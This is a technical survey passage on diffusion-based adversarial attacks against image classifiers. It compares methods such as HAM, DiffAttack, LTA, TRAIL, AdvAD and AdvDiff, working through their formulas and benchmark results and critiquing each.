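DiffAttack, the Adversarial Content Attack, SCA and IDATA all optimize a latent at one noise level and then run the sampler to produce an image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that small errors can build up from step to step and spoil the image, because nothing corrects the sampler after this single change. Their attack, HAM (Hierarchical Attacks with Manifold Awareness), changes the latent before each of the last 12 denoising steps.

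### The objection to a single change

The objection is only partly fair to DiffAttack. DiffAttack's gradient passes back through all five denoising steps, so the optimized change to the latent already accounts for the effect of denoising. Jiang and colleagues also point to a problem other than accumulated error. They think fooling the classifier conflicts with staying close to the photograph, so optimizing one latent for both gives a poor compromise. Spreading the changes over more steps wouldn't remove that conflict.

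To test their objection, Wang and colleagues compared the noise that the network predicts on the clean path with the noise it predicts on the attacked path. At each step they took the inner product

$$\big\langle \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{clean}},t),\ \epsilon_\theta(\hat z_t,t)\big\rangle .$$

By this measure, the single-latent attacks moved further and further from the clean path, especially at the last step, while HAM stayed much closer to it.

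An inner product does not separate a vector's length from its direction. If the clean prediction is $(3,4)$, its inner product with itself is 25. Its inner product with an attacked prediction of $(7,1)$ is also 25, although the two point in different directions, while its inner product with $(1.5,2)$ is only 12.5, although those two point in the same direction. The drop at the last step may also come partly from how the predicted noise is calculated, which is the gap between the latent and its estimated clean part, divided by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. A discrepancy of 0.01 in that gap changes the prediction by about 0.014 when $1-\alpha_t$ is 0.5, but by 0.1 when it is 0.01.

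More importantly, the test measures distance from the clean path, not from the image manifold. An attack that replaced one fire engine with another, equally realistic one would change the predictions a lot, but the picture would still be natural. An attack that did nothing would get a perfect score. So the test shows that single-latent attacks change the path more than HAM does, but not that they leave the manifold.

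### One step of the algorithm

HAM inverts the photograph through 12 steps of a 30-step schedule and stores the clean latents $z_t^*$. It then works back from the noisiest latent, repeating the same routine at each noise level.

The program first simulates the rest of the denoising. It takes the current latent $z_t$ all the way to a picture, lets the surrogate score it, and sends the gradient of the cross-entropy back to $z_t$. Momentum adds 0.9 times the total from the previous, noisier level:

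$$g_t=0.9\,g_{t+1}+\nabla_{z_t}J(x',y).$$

HAM's first gradient passes through 12 simulated steps, the next through 11, and so on, for a total of 78. DiffAttack runs the altered latent through 150 steps over its 30 iterations. This helps to explain why HAM takes 21.6 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, compared with 29.9 for DiffAttack. Backpropagation needs the most memory at the first level, which has the most steps ahead of it.

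Next, the program removes the part of the gradient that lies along the predicted noise $\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$:

$$\Pi_\perp(g_t)=g_t-\frac{g_t\cdot\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|_2^2}\,\epsilon.$$

Wang and colleagues treat the predicted noise $\epsilon$ as perpendicular to the manifold of noisy latents, so they expect $g_t$ to point along the manifold once its projection onto $\epsilon$ is subtracted. For example, if $g_t=(3,1)$ and $\epsilon=(1,2)$, their inner product and the squared length of $\epsilon$ are both 5, so the program subtracts $\epsilon$ once and gets $(2,-1)$. This is perpendicular to $\epsilon$, since $2\times1-1\times2=0$.

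The update then keeps only the signs:

$$\hat z_t=z_t+s_t\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\Pi_\perp(g_t)\big),\qquad s_t=0.035\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_{12}}}.$$

In the example, the signs are $(1,-1)$, and the inner product of this vector with $(1,2)$ is $-1$, so the two are not perpendicular. Taking signs after projecting puts back some of what the projection removed. Normalizing the length instead would have kept the step perpendicular. The factor $s_t$ makes the steps smaller as the noise fades. When the noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ is a quarter of its starting value, each number moves by 0.0175 instead of 0.035.

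The program then gives each channel of the altered latent the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the stored clean latent:

$$\hat z_t\leftarrow\mu(z_t^*)+\sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t-\mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}.$$

Suppose a clean channel is $(1,2,3)$ and the attack changes it to $(1,3,5)$, which raises the mean from 2 to 3 and doubles the spread. The correction subtracts 3, halves the result and adds 2, which restores $(1,2,3)$ exactly. If the attack had instead produced $(3,2,1)$, the mean and spread would be unchanged, so the correction would do nothing even though the values are in reverse order.

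Wang and colleagues call this dynamic manifold alignment, but it only matches two statistics per channel. It is still useful because it cancels any uniform shift of a channel, such as raising the whole initial noise by 0.1.

Finally, the sampler takes one ordinary DDIM step from the aligned latent, using a modified noise prediction, and the routine repeats at the next noise level. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also updates the latent across successive denoising steps, but it guides the updates with the probabilities the target model returns when queried instead of a surrogate's gradient.

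### Guidance without a prompt

In an ordinary attention block, the image features pass through self-attention and then through cross-attention, which brings in the prompt. HAM skips the cross-attention and runs the self-attention layer a second time, with the same weights and no retraining. The first pass mixes information between regions and adds the result to the features. The second pass computes new queries, keys and values from those mixed features, uses them to compute new attention weights between regions, and adds its result to the features. Wang and colleagues think the first pass establishes the overall structure and the second uses that structure to repair local inconsistencies left by the attack.

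They drop the prompt because they think that an ambiguous or badly matched prompt gives conflicting signals, which classifier-free guidance then feeds into the path at every step. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, also think that guidance can push samples off the manifold, but they attribute this to extrapolation at guidance scales above 1, which can leave the manifold even if the prompted and empty-prompt predictions are both on it. They keep the prompt, blend the two predictions with a scale between 0 and 1, and add the noise back using the empty-prompt prediction. According to *CACFG* (2026), Karras and colleagues hold instead that guidance pulls samples towards the manifold, because the model strays into sparsely populated regions more often without a prompt than with one.

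Wang and colleagues have better support for thinking that the prompt is dispensable by the time HAM starts, well into the denoising schedule. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) found that cross-attention matters in the early steps, when the picture's content is laid out, and that the later steps improve quality without it. But if the text has little influence on the later steps, it can't do much harm there either, unless a high guidance scale amplifies it.

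In DiffAttack's ablation, by contrast, adding prompt guidance made the images fool more models. The two findings are compatible if prompts help an attack find the object but somewhat reduce image quality. In HAM's ablation, replacing guidance with the double self-attention improved the images but did not improve transfer.

### The tangent-space theorem

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about the gradient before the projection. Write $\Pi_N$ for the part of a vector perpendicular to the manifold of noisy latents at level $t$, and $\Pi_T$ for the part tangent to it. The theorem states that

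$$\big\|\Pi_N(\nabla_{z_t}J)\big\|_2\ll\big\|\Pi_T(\nabla_{z_t}J)\big\|_2,$$

so a gradient that has passed back through the denoising already points almost entirely along the manifold.

The geometry comes from *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints* (Chung, Sim and colleagues, 2022). They assume that clean images form a low-dimensional, locally flat surface, that the data cover it evenly, and that the network has minimized its training loss perfectly. Noisy images then concentrate in a thin shell around the surface, and the one-shot estimate of the clean image acts locally as a perpendicular projection onto it. If the surface is the horizontal axis of a plane, the denoiser sends $(a,b)$ to $(a,0)$. A loss gradient of $(3,4)$ at the clean point becomes $(3,0)$ at the noisy one, because moving the noisy point vertically doesn't change the denoised result.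 HAM's theorem extends this argument from the one-shot estimate to a chain of DDIM steps.

Real images don't cover a flat surface evenly, and Chung and colleagues concede that the flatness assumption may limit the theory's practical use. The theorem also makes the projection look unnecessary, because if the gradient has almost no perpendicular part, the projection has almost nothing to remove.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, did find a large part of the gradient to remove. They generated pictures from random noise and pushed the sampler towards a wrong label in the last fifth of its steps. About two-thirds of the gradient's squared length lay along the score, the direction opposite to the predicted noise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their gradient came straight from the partly denoised picture, without passing back through the denoiser.

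In their tests, the projection helped most when the push was strong. At the strongest setting, it lowered FID from 69.4 to 44.9 and barely changed the success rate (99.6% compared with 100%). With each method at its best setting, the FIDs were close (33.9 against 34.7). At the weakest setting, the projection cut the success rate from 97.1% to 50.1%, so the component it removed had been helping the attack. The tests used the same ResNet-50 to guide and evaluate these attacks, so they don't show whether the attacks transfer to other models.

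The predicted noise also may not be the right direction to remove, because HAM starts with a good deal of noise still in the latent. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that the score points directly at the nearest point of the clean manifold, but only in the limit as the noise vanishes. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) also finds this direct projection at low noise, but a coarser structure at high noise.

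Even in the limit, one vector can't cover every direction that leads off the manifold. In one test, Stanczuk and colleagues used a 10-dimensional sphere in 100-dimensional space. The sphere has 90 perpendicular directions at each point, and they used 400 score vectors to recover them. Removing one direction would leave 89. A single vector is enough for the shell of noisy images, which has only one perpendicular direction, but staying in the shell mainly means that the latent contains the right amount of noise, and doesn't guarantee a natural picture.

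### Transfer and image quality

Wang and colleagues tested HAM on the ImageNet-compatible dataset with four surrogate models and ten classifiers, all of which the DiffAttack paper also used, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, on the nine classifiers other than the surrogate, followed by the FID, which is 57.8 for unaltered images. ACA stands for the Adversarial Content Attack.

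| Surrogate model | Success: HAM | Success: DiffAttack | Success: ACA | FID: HAM | FID: DiffAttack | FID: ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 71.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 56.1 | 34.5 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 70.3 |
| Swin-B | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 68.6 |

The 10–20% improvement in transfer that Wang and colleagues report is relative. From ResNet-50, for instance, a rise from 60.4% to 66.6% counts as 10.2%. In percentage points, HAM beats DiffAttack by 4 to 8 from three of the surrogates and by almost 22 from Inception-v3, where DiffAttack is unusually weak. HAM beats the Adversarial Content Attack by 6 points from MobileNet-v2 and by 3 from ResNet-50, nearly ties with it from Swin-B, and loses to it by 6 from Inception-v3.

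HAM's images are much closer to the photographs than the Adversarial Content Attack's, with an LPIPS of about 0.20 compared with more than 0.71. They are also slightly closer than DiffAttack's, which have an LPIPS of 0.219 to 0.240. The claimed FID improvement of 1.0 to 1.2 over DiffAttack holds for three surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where HAM's transfer gain is largest, its FID is 2.5 points worse than DiffAttack's.

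The comparison includes only two pixel attacks, DIM and TIM, which are older methods that reach at most 45.4% on average. It omits the stronger S²I-FGSM.

HAM also inverts 40% of its schedule, while DiffAttack inverts only 25%, and deeper inversion tends to improve transfer by itself. IDATA also inverts 40% but changes the latent at only one level. Its lead over DiffAttack was about the same as HAM's with Swin-B as the surrogate model, but much smaller than HAM's with ResNet-50 or Inception-v3.

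### What each component contributes

The ablation uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and starts from a version that uses ordinary text guidance and changes the latent at every step. Replacing the text guidance with double self-attention lowers FID from 69.7 to 62.9 without improving transfer. Wang and colleagues then add momentum and the tangent projection together, which improves transfer considerably. Mean-and-variance matching improves transfer and appearance, and the complete attack has an FID of 61.9.

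Most of the visual gain thus comes from the change of guidance, but it could come from removing the prompt rather than from the second self-attention pass. Running the network as trained, with an empty prompt and no guidance, would separate the two effects. Momentum alone could also explain all the transfer gain that Wang and colleagues credit to momentum and projection together, since it improved transfer in the Adversarial Content Attack, which has no projection.

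Every version in the ablation changes the latent at all 12 steps, so none of them tests the original objection to changing it only once. A direct test would use all 12 gradients on the first latent, with the same guidance and alignment, and then denoise without further changes. The starting version's FID of 69.7 is well above the 62.9 that DiffAttack gets by changing a single latent. The settings differ, but this fits Wang and colleagues' own warning that changing the latent at every step can make errors accumulate faster, especially with a text prompt.

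## Attacks that optimize something other than the inverted noise

A noisy latent is hard to optimize. A small change to it can alter the image substantially, computing its gradient through the denoising steps takes a lot of computation, and the denoiser was not trained to produce adversarial images. Several researchers therefore change something else, such as the latent before noise is added, the prompt, the weights of the denoising network or the pixels themselves.

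### The clean latent

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can turn a photograph into a latent and back without any diffusion. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, attacked that clean latent because even DiffAttack's five denoising steps seemed to disturb the image too much. In Zheng's example, DiffAttack at its default settings turns the vegetable in the middle of a photograph into something else and removes a watermark from the background.

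Zheng's attack encodes the photograph, takes 30 steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate's cross-entropy and decodes the result. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, it cut the average accuracy of three other classifiers to 39.9%, compared with 53.3% for PGD, a standard pixel attack that takes repeated gradient steps. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it cut average accuracy only to 67.0%, and even FGSM, a pixel attack that takes a single step, lowered it further, to 62.7%. The comparison favours the latent attack because the pixel attacks could change a colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255, while Zheng's attack sets no bound on pixel changes.

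Zheng also distrusts FID for these images. FID compares features from an Inception network, and an image made to fool that network has distorted features by design. Zheng's alternative score divides a measure of lost accuracy by the loss of structural similarity. But for the latent attack, it measures the similarity loss against the autoencoder's copy instead of the original photograph, so it leaves out the damage done by encoding and decoding.

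### The Latent Transfer Attack

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) develop the same idea into a much stronger attack, LTA. They argue that pixel gradients pick out fine textures that matter to one architecture and are easily lost when the image is resized. The decoder turns small changes to a latent into smooth, broad changes to the image, which they expect to affect more classifiers. On this view, an attacker can use the autoencoder without the diffusion process.

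LTA encodes the photograph at 256 by 256 pixels, which gives a latent of 4,096 values, and minimizes

$$L(z)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[J(r(D(z)),y)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|D(z)_i-x_i|-c,\,0\big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy, $r$ is a random transformation and $n$ is the number of colour values. The limit $c$ is 16 levels out of 255, and the weight $\lambda$ is 10.

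The first term makes the attack work when the image is resized or cropped in slightly different ways. Most of the classifiers take smaller images than the decoder produces, so the image has to be shrunk or cropped first, and a fragile attack may not survive this. At each iteration, LTA samples four transformations and averages the loss over the results. Each transformation resizes the image to between 224 and 288 pixels using a randomly chosen interpolation method, then crops near the centre.

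The second term penalizes colour values that move beyond the limit. Shaar and colleagues use a penalty because clipping the pixels and encoding them again would not preserve the structure of the latent, and a bound on the latent does not correspond to a fixed bound on the pixels. But the penalty is weak. If every colour value overshot the limit by five levels, the penalty would add only about 0.2 to the loss, while cutting the true label's probability from 1% to 0.1% would lower the loss by 2.3.

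LTA runs 150 iterations of Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. After every tenth iteration, it blurs the accumulated change to the latent with a small Gaussian kernel. The blur reduces a change at a single position to about 62% of its size and spreads the rest to neighbouring positions, but it barely affects a change shared by a whole region. With these settings, the last blur comes after the final iteration, just before decoding, so no later optimization step can repair any damage the blur does to the attack.

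#### Results against DiffAttack and pixel attacks

Shaar and colleagues tested LTA on 1,000 ImageNet images with nine classifiers. Their published averages include the surrogate model, so the table gives average success rates, in percent, recalculated over the other eight. "Best pixel attack" is the strongest of the six pixel attacks they ran.

| Surrogate model | Success: LTA | Success: DiffAttack | Success: best pixel attack | LPIPS: LTA | LPIPS: DiffAttack |
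|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7 | 45.9 | 82.2 (BFA) | 0.235 | 0.124 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5 | 56.1 | 89.4 (P2FA) | 0.238 | 0.131 |
| VGG-16 | 98.3 | 61.8 | 76.7 (ILPD) | 0.320 | 0.145 |

LTA outperforms DiffAttack by a wide margin, but it also changes the picture much more. Eight people looked at 50 images from each of several attacks and judged whether each image was original or modified. They took 57.0% of DiffAttack's images for originals, compared with 19.0% of LTA's, 19.2% of those from GI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel attack, and 91.5% of the untouched photographs. The panel was small, but the gap between the two latent attacks is large, and DiffAttack also has the lower FID (49.0, compared with 96.9 for LTA, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate).

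LTA's lead over the pixel attacks is also harder to interpret because LTA exceeds its own pixel limit. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close an image is to the original, based on the mean squared error, with higher values meaning closer. An image whose values all stay within 16 levels of the original can't have a PSNR below about 24. LTA averages 22.3, 22.0 and 18.8 from the three surrogates, while every pixel attack in the comparison averages at least 24.9. Some of LTA's excess comes from the autoencoder, whose copies average 26.0 without an attack.

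This matters most for VGG-16, where LTA's success is highest. Shaar and colleagues think that VGG-16's features are simpler and more generic, so images that exploit them fool almost every model. However, the attack also changed the VGG-16 images more, which may be enough to explain the result. Their PSNR of 18.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 29 levels per colour value, compared with about 20 for ResNet-50.

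LTA is strongest against the models that pixel attacks fool least often. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fools the transformer ViT-B 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best pixel attack and 29.4% for DiffAttack. It also gets past purification more often than DiffAttack. LTA takes 38 seconds per image on a V100 GPU, compared with 68 seconds for DiffAttack and half a second for GI-FGSM.

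#### What each component contributes

The ablation uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and its success rates include that model.

| Version | Success (%) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode, no attack | 10.2 | 0.118 |
| Latent optimization only | 96.8 | 0.369 |
| With transformations | 98.1 | 0.387 |
| With blurring | 82.0 | 0.204 |
| With transformations and blurring | 90.3 | 0.237 |
| Complete attack, with the pixel penalty | 89.9 | 0.235 |

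Nearly all of the attack's success comes from optimizing the latent. The transformations add 8.3 points when there is blurring but only 1.3 when there is none, so they mainly recover some of the success lost to blurring. Shaar and colleagues nevertheless call them the main driver of transfer. The penalty makes almost no difference, and varying its limit from 4 to 32 levels kept success between 89.5% and 89.9%.

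Blurring is the only component that makes the images much closer to the photographs, but it reduces transfer considerably. This result and IDATA's finding that restricting the attack to low frequencies lowered its success both count slightly against the argument that broad changes transfer better. In the Fourier analysis of 100 images, LTA's changes do contain relatively less fine detail than those of the other attacks, but they also tend to be larger.

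The natural next experiment would compare LTA and DiffAttack at the same LPIPS. LTA might not be able to match DiffAttack's 0.124, since encoding and decoding alone produces an LPIPS of 0.118 in this setup. Letting DiffAttack change the image more would be easier. In DiffAttack's ablation, removing the controls on the image made the attack transfer much better.

### The prompt embedding

An attack can also optimize the prompt. For DiffAttack, Chen and colleagues tried replacing the true category's name in the prompt with the surrogate's second most likely label, then optimizing the new text embedding to make the surrogate predict that label. This version transferred poorly to other models.

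*SCA* gives two further reasons not to alter the text. The prompt holds much of the image's meaning, so changing it could change the content, and text is discrete, so it is difficult to adjust smoothly with gradient methods. The second reason hardly applies to text embeddings, which are continuous vectors.

Jiang and colleagues found that optimizing the prompt can preserve an image's content better than optimizing the initial noise. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the version of APA that optimizes the prompt embedding changed images less than the version that optimizes the noise, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.23. However, it fooled unseen classifiers less often, 62.1% of the time compared with 88.0%. It still transferred slightly better than the Adversarial Content Attack, which reached 59.5% in the same tests, and changed the images far less than that attack, which had an LPIPS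 of 0.37.

They explain that the attack is weaker because the prompt influences the image only indirectly, through the network's noise predictions, while the latent corresponds to the image directly. This indirect influence probably also helps to preserve the content, as does APA's preparation, which fine-tunes LoRA weights, a small set of additions to the network, on noisy copies of the photograph. After this training, the network tends to return to the same picture even when an attacker disturbs its input.

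### The network's weights

*TRAIL* (2025) changes the denoising network itself. It argues that attacks using a frozen Stable Diffusion model face a distribution mismatch, because the model was trained to produce ordinary images rather than adversarial ones. *TRAIL* therefore adapts the network to each photograph so that it normally produces an adversarial version of that photograph.

Let $x_\theta$ be the image that a network with weights $\theta$ recovers from a noisy copy of the photograph. In outline, the adaptation minimizes

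$$-J(x_\theta,y)+\lambda\,\|x_\theta-x\|_2^2$$

over the weights. The first term rewards the surrogate's mistakes, and the second keeps the picture close to the photograph. *TRAIL* makes 100 updates to Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a learning rate of 0.00001 and saves memory by backpropagating through a single denoising step. It then adds noise to the photograph, up to step 8 of an 80-step schedule, and denoises it with the adapted network, using adversarial gradients to steer each step.

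Adapting the denoising network removes the need for inversion, because the attack can start from ordinary random noise. The attack can also optimize the network's hundreds of millions of weights instead of a few thousand latent values. A frozen denoiser tends to weaken the attack by removing unusual patterns, but an adapted one has been trained to add them.

The attack requires extra computation, because every photograph needs its own training run and the attacker has to restore the original weights before starting on the next. A less obvious drawback is that once the weights are changed for the attack, the network can no longer be relied on to produce natural images, which is part of the reason for using a diffusion model. *TRAIL* depends on the distance term, the small updates and the shallow noising to preserve the picture.

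In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a diffusion model for each image before *TRAIL*, which describes itself as the first attack to adapt a diffusion model at test time. Their attack adds noise to a photograph of a face, then changes the resulting latent, the network's weights or both. They also directly compared changing the latent with changing the weights. The loss rewards a difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and generated pictures and penalizes the LPIPS distance between them.

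The table gives their black-box results on 500 faces, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a ResNet-18 that recognizes 307 people as the target. The untouched photographs have an FID of 30.7.

| What the attack changes | Success (%) | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 59.2 | 115.0 | 206 |
| Network weights | 100.0 | 96.9 | 67 |
| Both | 100.0 | 94.4 | 65 |

Changing the weights was more successful, faster and less damaging. But Wang and colleagues take gradients from the surrogate while checking the target's output, and continue fine-tuning until the target makes a mistake, so 100% is not a transfer rate in the sense used for the other attacks. When the attack used the target's own gradients, the choice of variable hardly mattered. Optimizing the latent gave 100.0% success with an FID of 37.9, and optimizing the weights gave 99.2% with an FID of 36.6.

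APA fine-tunes its weights only to reproduce the photograph, while *TRAIL* also fine-tunes its weights to fool the classifier.

### A diffusion schedule without a diffusion model

In *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. They regard the generator as an obstacle because its unpredictability can alter textures and objects that the attack does not need to change, so they keep the sampler's mathematics and drop the trained network.

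AdvAD works on pixels. It mixes the photograph with one fixed array of Gaussian noise, $\epsilon_0$, as if to start an ordinary diffusion. If the sampler used $\epsilon_0$ as its "predicted" noise at every step, it would return exactly the original photograph, because that is the noise that went in. The attack changes this prediction slightly at each step:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\Pi\Big(\epsilon_0-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log(1-p_y)\Big).$$

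Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the true label when it sees the current estimate of the final image. The projection $\Pi$ keeps every value of $\hat\epsilon_t$ close to $\epsilon_0$. Writing $\delta_t=\epsilon_0-\hat\epsilon_t$ for the change and $\rho_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to signal, Li and colleagues show that the final image is

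$$x'=x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-\rho_{t-1})\,\delta_t,\qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\frac{\xi}{\rho_T}.$$

Since $\rho_0$ is zero, the coefficients add up to $\rho_T$, and the total change to any pixel can't exceed $\xi$, which is set to 8/255.

The random noise cancels out of the formula, and the same substitution removes it from the intermediate estimates that the classifier scores. AdvAD is in effect an iterative pixel attack that takes its step sizes from a diffusion schedule but uses no learned model of what natural images look like.

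AdvAD's changes are small mainly because of its loss, $\log(1-p_y)$. Unlike DiffAttack's loss, it has a gradient that fades as $p_y$ approaches zero, so AdvAD almost stops once the attack has succeeded. It also rarely overshoots because it takes 1,000 tiny steps.

With access to the target's gradients, AdvAD succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images across four classifiers, and the largest change to a colour value averaged about three to four levels. On ResNet-50, its LPIPS was 0.0005, compared with 0.113 for DiffAttack and 0.338 for the Adversarial Content Attack, which also had lower success rates (96.6% and 89.8%). AdvAD took about two seconds per image, much less than either.

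But AdvAD's images rarely fool classifiers other than the one they were made on. Those made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and VGG-19 only 15% to 23% of the time, and such classifiers mislabel around a tenth of the photographs even without an attack. Using 10 steps instead of 1,000 raised this to between 38% and 44%, but raised LPIPS to 0.055. At that setting, AdvAD fooled the classifiers only slightly more often than PGD, which reached 36% to 41% with an LPIPS of 0.052.

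A variant called AdvAD-X aims for the smallest possible changes to the image. It skips the steps at which the classifier is already wrong and weakens the changes outside the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision. Many of the remaining changes are smaller than half a colour level, so saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would round them away. The attack succeeds on 99.4% to 100% of images, but only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network.

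### Denoising inside a pixel attack

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* introduces Diff-PGD, which also changes pixels but still uses the trained diffusion model. At each iteration, the classifier scores a copy of the current image that has been noised and then denoised, and the attack updates the image's pixels, keeping them within 16 levels of the photograph. Changes that the denoiser would remove do not affect the score, so the attack favours those that survive, which also helps the images withstand purification. The standard version runs 10 iterations, each with three denoising steps from a 50-step schedule. Adding more noise allows larger edits but preserves less of the original. The attack produces an image that stays within the pixel bound and a denoised copy that looks more natural. Both transferred better from ResNet-50 to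 four related networks than images made with PGD.

### What holds the content in place

Each choice of variable leaves a different part of the system to protect the photograph.

| What the attack changes | Example | What holds the content in place |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | Adversarial Content Attack | A bound on the noise and a penalty on distance from the photograph |
| Partly inverted latent | DiffAttack | The layout already in the latent, and the self-attention loss |
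| Clean latent | LTA | The photograph's own latent as the starting point, and blurring |
| Prompt embedding | APA, prompt version | Unchanged initial noise and a network tuned to the photograph |
| Network weights | *TRAIL* | Shallow noising, small updates and a distance penalty |
| Pixels | AdvAD | A pixel bound and a loss that fades after success |
| Pixels, scored after denoising | Diff-PGD | A pixel bound and a short denoising run |

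Only a pixel bound guarantees a limit on how much an image changes, and Diff-PGD's bound doesn't cover the denoised copy. In tests by Li and colleagues, the largest change in Diff-PGD's images averaged about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, four times the bound. The other attacks use penalties, which optimization can increase to make the attack stronger, as it does in LTA.

The starting point probably matters more than the penalty. A clean latent specifies the whole picture, and the decoder mostly turns each part of the latent into the corresponding patch of the image. LTA can therefore badly spoil surfaces and colours, but an attack on the initial noise could also move a fire engine across the road, which LTA would have trouble doing.

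## Starting from random noise instead of a real image

An attacker can also start from random noise instead of a photograph. A generator turns the noise into a new picture of a chosen class, such as a fire engine. The attacker searches for noise, or steers the generation, until people recognize the picture as a fire engine but the classifier labels it as something else. This avoids inversion errors, but the new picture lacks the label that a photograph would come with.

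### Searching a GAN's noise input

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) proposed this kind of attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let $\mathcal O$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give an image and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

$$\{x\in\mathcal O \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

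The definition doesn't mention an original image. It covers both pixel-bounded adversarial images and ordinary photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign doesn't have to copy the old one, as long as people still recognize what it is.

Their generator is a GAN, $g(z,y)$, which takes noise $z$ and a class $y$. A second classifier, $c$, learns alongside it. The attack draws random noise $z^0$ and then adjusts $z$ to minimize

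$$-\log f(y_a\mid g(z,y))+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y)),$$

where $y_a$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and $m$ is the number of noise values. The first term fools the classifier. The last one asks $c$ to keep recognizing the intended class, in the hope that the two classifiers make different mistakes. The middle term has the same form as LTA's pixel penalty, but it isn't there to protect a picture. It keeps each search near its own random start, because otherwise every search might end at the same image.

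The result may no longer show class $y$, so Song and colleagues had five online workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image showed no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time.

They then attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical limit on how often small pixel changes can succeed. They made 1,000 images per digit for each classifier. All of the images fooled the classifier by construction, so the success rate was the share that people assigned to the intended digit. It was 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, while the certified limits for pixel attacks were 35.0% and 5.8%. The certificates remain valid because they cover only images close to a given original. For the digit 1, people accepted only about half of the images.

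After people removed the invalid images, the remaining ones transferred poorly. Images made to fool one network lowered a ResNet's accuracy only from 99.3% to 92.7%. Adding optimized pixel noise to the generated digits lowered it to 73.8%, which means much of the transfer came from this ordinary perturbation.

### AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff

GANs work poorly on large, varied images like those in ImageNet, so Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model in *AdvDiffuser*. Their attack starts from noise and takes PGD steps against the classifier during denoising. The class used to generate the image serves as its true label. AdvDiffuser also accepts a reference photograph, in which case it keeps the regions that matter most for recognizing the object and changes the rest. Chen and colleagues report success rates near 100% against the most robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

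Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, give a formula for a similar mixture of photograph and generation. If $m$ is a map of the important regions, with values from 0 to 1, each step combines the attacked latent $\tilde x_{t-1}$ with a noised copy of the photograph:

$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

The fraction of each value that comes from the photograph is $m$, so a value with $m=0.9$ is nine-tenths photograph. With $m=0$ everywhere, the method generates from noise alone, so starting from a real image and starting from noise are two ends of a range. *DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) similarly adapts one attack to different scenarios with a constraint on reconstruction.

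Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, object that PGD steps disturb the sampler and lower the quality of its images. They derive a step from Bayes' rule instead. A random sampler draws the next latent from a Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Suppose the logarithm of the classifier's probability for $y_a$ is roughly linear near $\mu$, with slope $h$. Weighting the Gaussian by that probability gives the exponent

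$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|_2^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+h^\top(x-\mu),$$

which belongs to another Gaussian with the same variance and its centre at $\mu+\sigma_t^2h$. AdvDiff therefore samples as usual and then adds a small shift:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The scale $s$ is 0.7 on ImageNet, so with a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, a value moves by 0.014. This guidance has little effect in the early steps because the classifier doesn't work on very noisy images.

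AdvDiff also changes the initial noise. After generating an image, it computes the gradient at that image, adds a multiple of the gradient to the initial noise and generates again. It does this for five rounds on ImageNet. Like the Adversarial Content Attack's skip gradient, this update bypasses the denoising network.

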